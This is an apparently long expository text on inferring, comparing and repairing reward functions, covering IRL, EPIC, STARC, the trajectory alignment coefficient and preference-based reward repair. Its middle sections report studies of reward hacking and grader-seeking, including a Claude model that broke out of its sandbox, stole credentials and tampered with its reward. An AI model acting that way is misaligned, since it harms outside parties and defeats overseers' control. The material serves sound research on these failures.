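Most of the improvement came from the separate adjustments for individual roads. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancelled the mistake. Such adjustments are useful for recommending routes, but they describe the road and its database entry more than what drivers like. A newly built road would also have no trips from which to learn an adjustment.

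Barnes and colleagues split two weeks of trips by date, so the test covers new trips on the same roads. Accuracy fell when they applied rewards learned in one region to another. They interpret this as evidence of local preferences, though the same drop would be expected if part of the reward describes particular roads. They did not test an imitator, and argue that one would be impractical at this scale. On a map with 1,000 road segments and three turns from each, a table of rewards has 3,000 entries, but a table of policies for every destination has 3 million.

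They also used predictions to choose between models of how drivers pick routes. The most accurate model assumed that drivers choose noisily among all routes for the next ten steps and then follow the best route from there. But it beat Boltzmann choice and maximum entropy by less than half a percentage point when all three used the full reward. Accuracy depended much more on what the reward could represent than on how the model assumed people choose.

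### Training a fresh agent on the inferred reward

In tasks too large to plan exactly, researchers predict behaviour by training a new agent on the inferred reward, then check whether it behaves like the original. It may not, even when the reward seemed to work for the original agent, because many methods train an agent and learn its reward at the same time. People compare the agent's latest attempts, the method updates the reward, and the agent trains on the update. The original agent has therefore learned from a long series of rewards, of which only the last remains to train the new one.

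McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze the final learned reward function, trained new agents on it from random starting weights, and scored those agents by the true reward. The preference comparisons came from a program that followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a misspecified choice model cannot explain the results.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps, with the same number of comparisons. Longer training improved the original agents, but new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse. A well-trained agent supplies mostly examples of good running, and they suspect that the reward then gives little information about how to get from stumbling to running, which a new agent has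 to learn.

Their second environment, a 20-by-20 grid divided into an inside and an outside room, shows another cause. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The original agents rarely went outside, so the data hardly constrained the reward there, and the network sometimes gave outside squares very high values by accident. As a result, some of the new agents earned almost nothing. Averaging the rewards of five separately trained networks fixed this, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one.

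A rough calculation shows why averaging helps. Suppose the best inside square is worth 10, and a network's values for 200 outside squares are random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. There is a 99% chance that at least one outside square gets a value above 10. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to about 2.2 and this chance to less than 0.1%. Averaging helps less if the networks share some of their errors, as they may when trained on similar data.

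These are small environments, and the effect of longer training did not appear in a simple grid. Later results are better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used people's preferences to correct reward functions, and new agents trained on the corrected rewards achieved near-optimal results in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as were used in the repair, so there is a limit to how far an agent can safely optimise the reward.

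The language-model studies described earlier also retrained models on inferred rewards, but they started from a model that already wrote fluently. Starting from a random agent is a harder test because, during training, the agent behaves in ways that the original data may not cover.

When a new agent fails, the training algorithm may be at fault. A control agent trained on a reward known to work can rule this out. A new agent can also pass when its reward only encodes the original agent's behaviour. In the original garden, for example, an agent trained with $\beta = 1$ on the logarithm of the robot's policy would take the detour on 73% of trips and pass. The test is therefore most informative when the new agent is trained in a changed environment and compared with the original agent there.

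### Does a trained policy pursue its training reward?

Engineers who trained an agent might hope to skip all this and predict its behaviour from the training reward, which they already know. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that this confuses what reward does during training with what the trained agent wants. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights $\theta$ after each action by

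$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta+\alpha\,G\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $G$ is the return, usually measured relative to the average. Suppose the robot's chance of taking the detour is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where $\theta$ is a single weight that starts at 0, so the chance starts at 50%. The robot takes the detour and earns 1 more than average. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, the weight rises to 0.2 and the chance to 55%.

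The return appears in this formula only as a multiplier. It strengthens whatever in the network led to the detour, which could be a flower detector or a habit of turning left. The formula does not require the network to represent or value reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, and argues that we should not expect training to produce such agents by default.

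Like the simulated mouse that headed for the dish, other agents have pursued something that accompanied the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), an agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

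Running to the end could mean that the agent was heading for the wall there or simply moving right. To find out, the researchers made the wall passable:

| Possible goal | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere | Passable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Goes through the wall |

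The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Its training method used a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have made the wrong prediction.

Similar errors appeared in other games. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all, although half were useless.

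Langosco and colleagues compare this with underdetermined rewards in IRL, and varying the environment helps with both. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them elsewhere. A maze agent needed more variation, and kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

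The study of the simulated mouse distinguished a wrong goal from incompetence by rescoring the policies with a different reward. Langosco and colleagues instead ask whether some reward function explains the agent's path better than a set of arbitrary habits does. In a small grid, they found a probability of over 99.9% that a policy that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that got stuck when it started somewhere new. The method is a form of Bayesian IRL, and they say it quickly comes to need too much computation in larger environments.

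Language models can learn such shortcuts from correct data. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always A. The model learned to choose by position, and its written reasoning no longer matched the answer it selected, so reading that reasoning would not have been a reliable way to predict its choice.

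### Models that seek what the grader rewards

One reason for expecting agents to ignore reward is also weaker for language models. The maze agent had no concept of reward when its training began, whereas a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests. If it reasons about what the grader will score highly and gets a high score as a result, the update strengthens that reasoning.

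*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from late in an OpenAI model's training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

One example could be a fluke, and a model may distrust what it reads in a prompt. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles and textbooks. They made two copies of the same model. One learned that graders prefer a compact style of Python code while, say, users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. They then measured

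$$\text{grader gap}=P(\text{compact}\mid\text{grader prefers compact})-P(\text{compact}\mid\text{grader prefers loops})$$

If one copy writes compact code 70% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. If the articles only made compact code more familiar, both copies would use it more and the gap would stay at zero. If the model gave more weight to users, the gap would be negative.

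During reinforcement learning of a version of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training, the grader gap tended to grow, while the corresponding gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. Late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had early in training. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it then needed to finish the task.

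Two checks support the measure. The gap was 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained to reward-hack, compared with 33 in the original. On short programming tasks, the measure also correctly identified whether the researchers had trained a model to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, notes that the test measures behaviour because a model can act on such beliefs without mentioning them.

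In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function, and its reasoning strongly emphasised satisfying the grader. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks.

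The same model appeared aligned where there was no clear grader or no harmful way to score well. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. They conclude that the model seeks reward within each episode. Because they chose environments that allowed cheating, the study shows that such training can produce this result but doesn't measure how common it is.

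These findings do not refute Turner's main point that being trained with reward does not by itself make a policy pursue reward. But they are evidence against assuming that trained models ignore reward, because some language models act on what they believe the grader wants, even against the user's instructions. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training.

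### Treating the training reward as a hypothesis

The training reward is therefore one hypothesis about what a policy pursues, and it needs the same tests as an inferred reward. For a chatbot trained to write code, an observer could compare at least these three:

| What the model might be doing | Grader and user agree | The model believes the grader wants something else | No grader is apparent |
|---|---|---|---|
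| Doing what the user asks | Follows the user | Follows the user | Follows the user |
| Seeking the grader's approval | Follows both | Follows the grader | Hard to predict |
| Repeating a habit that scored well | Repeats the habit | Repeats the habit | Repeats the habit |

If the habit happens to please users, all three produce the same behaviour in the first column, where most training and testing take place. A model might skip difficult software tests to satisfy a grader or because skipping them has always worked. Convincing the model that the grader now penalises skipped tests should stop the behaviour in the first case but not in the second.

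A single unusual level can be strong evidence about which goal the CoinRun agent pursues, while more runs through ordinary levels cannot settle the question. Suppose an engineer is 70% sure that the agent seeks the coin and 30% sure that it just moves right, and the agent then runs past a coin in the middle of a level. If a coin-seeking agent would do this 5% of the time and a right-moving agent 90% of the time, the engineer's confidence that the agent seeks the coin should fall to about 11%.

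Even then, a single goal may not be enough to describe the agent. The CoinRun agent still reached moved coins more often than an agent that could not see them would have, so the coin had some influence. Anthropic's model behaved well or badly depending on whether it could identify a grader. In such cases, the observer has to add the missing feature (the coin's position or the presence of a grader) to the reward, refit the reward to the new behaviour, and test it on situations that were not used in the refitting.

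## Measuring how far the agent's reward is from the stakeholders' preferences

Once an inferred reward predicts what the agent does in new situations, it can be compared with what the stakeholders want. Subtracting the numbers in one reward from those in the other is a poor way to do this, because a small difference can affect behaviour more than a large one. Suppose the residents' penalty for crossing the flower bed is 2.1 and the delivery robot's is 1.9. If going round the bed adds 5 steps, the residents want the robot to go round, but it crosses. A robot with a penalty of 50 goes round, as the residents want. It also goes round when the detour is 9 steps, although the residents would then rather it crossed.

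A useful measure should reflect how much the stakeholders could lose, not just count the situations where the two rewards disagree, because some disagreements hardly matter. On the short detour, the residents lose 0.1 per trip with the robot whose penalty is 1.9, while on the long detour they lose 3.9 per trip with the robot whose penalty is 50.

### EPIC

One test is to train a new agent on the inferred reward, as described earlier. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* how a wrong reward can pass this test. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

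Their alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two reward functions directly. It first removes potential shaping, the early payments that the agent later pays back, by adding some averages to the reward for each step:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

$S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action. If shaping gives a garden gate a potential of 10, every step out of the gate earns 10 less. The average reward for a step out of the gate also falls by 10, so subtracting the average cancels the change.

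EPIC then evaluates both adjusted rewards on a chosen collection of steps, called the *coverage distribution*, and calculates their correlation $\rho$. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Doubling every reward leaves the distance unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which an agent has to get round a wall. They measured the distance from several rewards to the true one, then trained agents on those rewards in a maze with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better, and training on the true reward gave −6.6:

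| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, both mixed | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | −29.1 |

For the three learned rewards, a small distance from the true reward went with a good return. Mirage, a reward designed to fool the measure, matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot and expert moves almost never do, so Mirage looks excellent unless the coverage includes both kinds of movement.

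Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, even under new dynamics, if the coverage includes the steps that the optimal agents would take. The limit can be very loose. For a task with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, with every possible step weighted equally, it is 64,000 times the distance multiplied by the size of the reward.

EPIC's averages also include steps that can't happen, such as jumping from the depot straight to the door. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these steps because they are unlike its training data, which would make the distance inaccurate too.

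### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the environment's dynamics into account. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that all follow three steps:

1. Remove both potential shaping and next-state redistribution, the two changes that leave the ranking of policies intact.
2. Divide the result by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

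One formula for the removal is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ follows the real dynamics and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under any fixed policy, such as moving at random.

In the garden, we can treat each route as a single action and let the robot stay at its depot for a return of 0. The formula then subtracts the average return of the three options:

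| Flower penalty | Returns (cross, detour, stay) | Minus their average | Divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 5.1, 5, 0 | 1.73, 1.63, −3.37 | 0.42, 0.40, −0.82 |
| 2.1 | 4.9, 5, 0 | 1.60, 1.70, −3.30 | 0.40, 0.42, −0.82 |
| 50 | −43, 5, 0 | −30.33, 17.67, 12.67 | −0.81, 0.47, 0.34 |

Half the straight-line distance between two rows gives a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale, penalties of 1.9 and 2.1 are only 0.02 apart, while 2.1 and 50 are 0.84 apart. Penalties of 2.1 and 50 both make the detour the best option, but crossing is better than staying at the depot only when the penalty is 2.1.

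The distance depends on the options available. If the robot can't stay at the depot, the distance between 1.9 and 2.1 becomes 1, because the two values give opposite rankings of the only two routes. The distance between 2.1 and 50 becomes 0.

This follows from what STARC guarantees. Let $R$ be the target reward, $J$ the expected return it gives each policy, and $\hat R$ the agent's reward. If the agent switches from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that is at least as good according to $\hat R$, then

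$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

The loss is measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst possible policies. With only two routes, that gap is 0.1, and picking the wrong route loses all of it. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit of the same form, so a large distance means that some switch between policies that looks harmless under $\hat R$ causes a large loss. The constant $U$ depends on the environment and on the version of STARC, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't guarantee a loss of at most 10%.

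EPIC has no lower limit of this kind. It doesn't remove next-state redistribution, and it can give a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found that regret had a correlation of 0.86 with a STARC distance and 0.78 with EPIC.

Calculating a STARC distance requires the target reward and either the dynamics or samples from them. Using samples makes the result noisy. In a simulated robot-arm task, the researchers used a version in which opposite rewards are 2 apart, and estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the four test rewards correctly, so they were useful for comparing candidates but not accurate enough to use in the guarantee.

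The target reward is harder to obtain, since nobody can observe it. Researchers building a benchmark can write one themselves. For other cases, Gleave and colleagues suggest a stand-in reward fitted to a large amount of human data. If the stand-in is within 0.1 of the target and the agent's reward is within 0.2 of the stand-in, the agent's reward is within 0.3 of the target. But the residents can't measure how close their stand-in is to the target, so they have to judge it by the quality of their recorded preferences.

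### Comparing rankings of behaviour

People who can't write a reward function can often still rank behaviours. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings in the *trajectory alignment coefficient*:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ counts pairs tied only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

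In their example, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked by reward. A person would probably rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

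This coefficient may look acceptable even though the reversed pair determines whether a dangerous car goes out on the road, because it counts every pair equally. A reward that was wrong only about two nearly identical safe trips would get the same score, so it is important to check which pairs are reversed.

Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners took part in a test of whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards. They saw pairs of reward functions for a small grid world where an agent must find food and water, along with an expert's ranking of 12 runs. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. Their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale when they had the coefficient.

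The "expert" ranking came from the score used to judge the agents, so the study shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right. Real experts make mistakes and may disagree. In this grid world, coefficients from 12 runs closely tracked those from 1,200, but a larger task may need more than 12.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task, choosing eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. This time, one of the researchers judged video clips by eye. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs when the practitioners could see the coefficient, and in 20% when they couldn't. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even with the coefficient, people changed the weights 44 times on average.

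The researchers therefore also turned the coefficient into a training objective, so that an algorithm could find the weights. Anyone who does this needs a separate set of comparisons to evaluate the resulting reward, because it has been fitted to the comparisons used in training.

The coefficient is quick to calculate, which matters when training is slow. A top-level agent for the racing game Gran Turismo 7, for example, takes about ten days to train. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write many candidate rewards and trained agents only on those with the highest coefficients. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also uses the coefficient to avoid resource-intensive training, but notes that it is a strong measure only when there are many diverse runs.

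### Test questions for an agent

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) defines an agent as aligned if its behaviour is optimal under the person's reward. It proposes testing for alignment with a short set of questions that an aligned agent must answer correctly.

For each situation, the test subtracts the expected features of a worse action from those of the best one. An aligned robot's weights must give every such difference a positive score. Many of these conditions are redundant, so the test leaves them out.

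Suppose the residents lose 1 per step and 3 for trampled flowers. When the detour takes 5 steps, going round is best for them. This takes two more steps than crossing but spares the flowers, so a robot with step cost $c$ and flower penalty $w$ agrees with them only if $w>2c$. When the detour takes 9 steps, crossing is best, and the robot agrees only if $w<6c$. Asking the robot which route it prefers in each garden therefore tests both conditions. A robot with $c=1$ and $w=50$ prefers the detour in both gardens, which is wrong when the detour takes 9 steps.

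In a grid world with an island surrounded by water, two questions were enough to verify any robot that met the method's assumptions. In a driving simulator, the researchers first had to learn the person's preferences from comparisons. With a simulated person, one test of six questions classified every reward correctly. A pilot with real people produced a test that was 72% accurate.

The proof assumes that the robot optimises perfectly and that its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. If the robot's reward also depends on something that no question varies, such as noise, the robot can pass the test and still behave badly. The robot's answers must also reflect the reward it acts on. The language models described earlier gave consistent answers about which outcomes they preferred, but those preferences had no detectable effect on how hard they worked.

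Watching what the robot does in selected situations avoids relying on its stated preferences, but Brown and colleagues point out that this can't prove exact alignment. A robot that chooses at random may do the right thing when tested and something else next time.

### Sanity checks for hand-written rewards

Anyone with a reward function's code can look for obvious mistakes before collecting any data. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks for such mistakes and applies them to published rewards for self-driving cars.

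One check uses the reward function to rank two outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way. The researchers compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions they could evaluate, seven scored the car that crashed higher.

Another check finds the crash risk at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If $G$ is the return of each outcome and $p$ is the chance of a safe trip, the indifference point satisfies

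$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{safe trip})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

For the car that earns 10, 0 or −50, $p$ is 5/6, or five safe trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, driving that averages one crash every 55 km is worth as much under this reward function as the outcome that earns 0. Raising that break-even distance to 100,000 km per crash would require a crash penalty of about 100,000 instead of 50.

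None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious one would approve of a driver who crashes 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

Knox and colleagues say designers can keep a very large penalty from teaching an untrained agent never to move by starting from a competent policy, or by raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its correct value.

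Another check is for rewards based on how the agent drives rather than on the outcome. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. A further check is for loopholes that trained agents have learned to exploit. The remaining four checks only give warnings. They cover a missing consideration, a consideration counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error, which can fit a reward to a particular algorithm and length of training.

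### Rewards for language models

Most tests of language-model rewards check whether a reward model ranks the answers to a prompt in the same order as people do. These tests miss the ambiguity described earlier, in which a reward can shift by the same amount for every answer to a prompt. The shift matters when a developer uses the scores to pick the best training examples from many prompts.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how well reward models select data. They trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating, used each model to keep the top-scoring 30% of answers across all prompts, and checked the quality of those answers against human ratings. Among the larger models, the one trained without this information was slightly better on the usual test, ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%). But the answers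 it selected across prompts had ratings 0.12 lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

Another way to measure the gap is to train a model on the inferred reward. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) compares this model with one trained on the true reward, dividing the first model's true reward by the second's. A ratio near 1 is a good result, but the ratio depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If the two models earn 8 and 10, the ratio is 0.8. Subtracting 5 from every reward changes neither model's behaviour, but it lowers the ratio to 0.6. Reporting both models' rewards alongside the untrained model's would avoid this problem.

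### Choosing a measure

The choice depends mostly on what the observer has:

| What the observer has | Suitable measure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The reward's code | Sanity checks | Whether the reward is right in less obvious cases |
| People's rankings of runs | Trajectory alignment coefficient | Runs nobody ranked, and how serious each error is |
| A near-optimal agent that can answer questions | Value alignment verification | Features outside the test, and whether the agent acts on its answers |
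| The target reward or a trusted stand-in, with samples of the environment | STARC | Behaviour in environments with other dynamics |
| The target reward or a trusted stand-in, but not the future dynamics | EPIC | Steps outside the coverage distribution |

The sanity checks are worth running first because they need only a few calculations. For the delivery robot, the residents could work out how many extra steps it can take to avoid the flowers before going through them would earn more reward, and whether they would accept the same number. They could then rank a dozen runs, including some with long detours, some through the flowers and some where the robot stays at the depot.

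## Editing the reward to change behaviour

Suppose the residents want the delivery robot to take the 5-step detour on 95% of trips instead of 73%. With a step cost of 1 and $\beta$ at 1, its chance of going round is the logistic function of $w-2$, so the flower penalty has to rise from 3 to

$$w=2+\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 4.94$$

Errors in the inference carry over to any edit based on it. For example, if the robot's $\beta$ is really 0.5, a penalty of 4.94 produces the detour on only 81% of trips, and the residents would need a penalty of 7.89.

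Adding to the robot's existing flower penalty is safer than overwriting it, at least in the garden where the observer watched the robot. Several combinations of step cost and flower penalty explained the original 73% detour rate equally well, including a step cost of 2 with a flower penalty of 5. If that combination is the true one, overwriting the penalty with 4.94 lowers it slightly, and the detour rate falls to 72%. Adding 1.94 to the existing penalty gives 95% under all of these combinations. The rate can still fall short if the observer has the wrong $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the true penalty is 4, adding 1.94 gives 88%.

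Few real reward functions have a single number to change. Depending on what they can access, people rewrite the reward by hand, learn a correction to it, lower it around particular states, change the weights of readable criteria, or leave it unchanged and offer the agent an extra incentive.

### Trial and error by hand

Most designers write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, then change the reward and repeat. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

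Designers often add points for progress to help the agent learn. In the moon-lander study by Muslimani and colleagues described earlier, 10 of the 11 people who tuned a reward settled on one that gave such points frequently. Improvised points often change which policy is best, which designers could avoid by adding the points as potential shaping.

Booth and colleagues tested what else can go wrong, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Muslimani and colleagues later used the same kind of task to test the trajectory alignment coefficient. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

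The researchers call a reward *overfit* if it beats another reward under one learning algorithm and its settings but loses to it across a wider range of algorithms and settings. They drew on 5,196 reward functions and varied the discount factor, the learning rate and the algorithm. When they ranked the rewards by the true scores of the resulting agents, the rankings were largely uncorrelated between set-ups. An engineer who tunes a reward and later switches algorithms may therefore have to start again.

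They also asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this grid. They report that 68% overfit their reward and, more worryingly, that 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they wanted. The experts tended to score how good each situation was compared with the others, while the algorithm adds the scores up over time.

A reward function can rank states in an order that looks sensible and still encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose an expert assigns a reward of 1 for being fed, 0.7 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. If the food is six moves from the water, an agent that walks back and forth between them to eat averages about 0.57 per step. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking averages at least 0.64, so it earns more by never eating.

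Language models now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual loop. A language model reads the task description and often the environment's code, then writes several reward functions. A learning algorithm trains an agent on each one, and the language model revises the best reward using feedback from training. In one round on a button-pressing task, agents trained on eight candidate rewards had success rates from 0% to 89%.

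These methods typically produce rewards that score much higher on benchmarks than those people write, but the gains come from a few simple design choices. Researchers tested 30 choices, drawn from earlier methods and their own ideas, and only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and keeping the best version of the agent from each training run. Extra rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted the reward's coefficients rather than its structure.

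Benchmark scores also don't measure some of what people care about. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and judged whether each had done the task as they expected. On a set of humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and both researchers found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards. In another simulation, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg.

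This study had only two raters, so it can't measure how common such behaviour is. It does show that automating the search leaves the hardest part to people, who must still supply a score that reflects what the stakeholders want, or notice when the search has satisfied the score in an unacceptable way.

### Learning a correction from comparisons

A hand-written reward may be wrong in only a few places. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keeps the original reward and learns what to add to it:

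$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ is a neural network that starts at zero. The method also needs a *reference policy*, some existing way of doing the task that gives people something to compare with. It need not be good. The method then repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from this agent and from the reference policy.
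3. Ask people which run they prefer in each pair of one agent run and one reference run.
4. Fit the correction again to all the answers so far.

The fitting minimises a loss with three parts:

$$L(g)=L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1\,\underset{\text{proxy right}}{\text{average}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\lambda_2\,\underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\text{average}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

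Here $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a run $\tau$, and $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which trains the corrected reward to agree with people's answers. The $\lambda_1$ term discourages changes to the reward of runs that the original reward already ranked correctly. Where the original ranking was wrong, the $\lambda_2$ term discourages changes to the reward of the run people preferred, so the easiest way to fix the ranking is to lower the reward of the other run.

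The garden example shows why lowering the reward for unwanted behaviour works better than raising the reward for the reference policy's behaviour. Suppose the designers forgot the flower penalty, which should be 4, and there is also a 4-step path round the bed. The proxy reward is 7 for crossing the bed, 6 for the 4-step path and 5 for the 5-step detour, so the robot crosses. The reference policy takes the detour, which the residents prefer to crossing. If the correction raises the detour's reward above 7, the robot copies the reference policy and never takes the shorter path. If it lowers the reward for crossing below 5, the robot switches to the 4-step path, which is the best route.

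This depends on the proxy reward being too high rather than too low. If the proxy had set the value of the 4-step path too low, at 4, the corrected robot would settle on the 5-step detour. Comparing the detour with itself would never reveal that a better route exists. The researchers describe a similar case in which the method beats the reference policy but stops short of the best one. An optional exploration step can help by comparing other pairs of policies, but it isn't practical for complicated rewards, so the main experiments omit it.

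The experiments cover four simulated tasks, each with a known flaw in the proxy:

| Task | What the proxy gets wrong | What an agent trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that nobody can merge |
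| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

Within the number of comparisons tested, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks. After two corrections, it was well ahead on three tasks and tied with learning a reward from scratch on the traffic task. The alternatives were also less stable. After 1,800 comparisons on the tomato task, a reward learned from scratch gave points for every visit to a tomato rather than only the first, so the agent stayed at one tomato.

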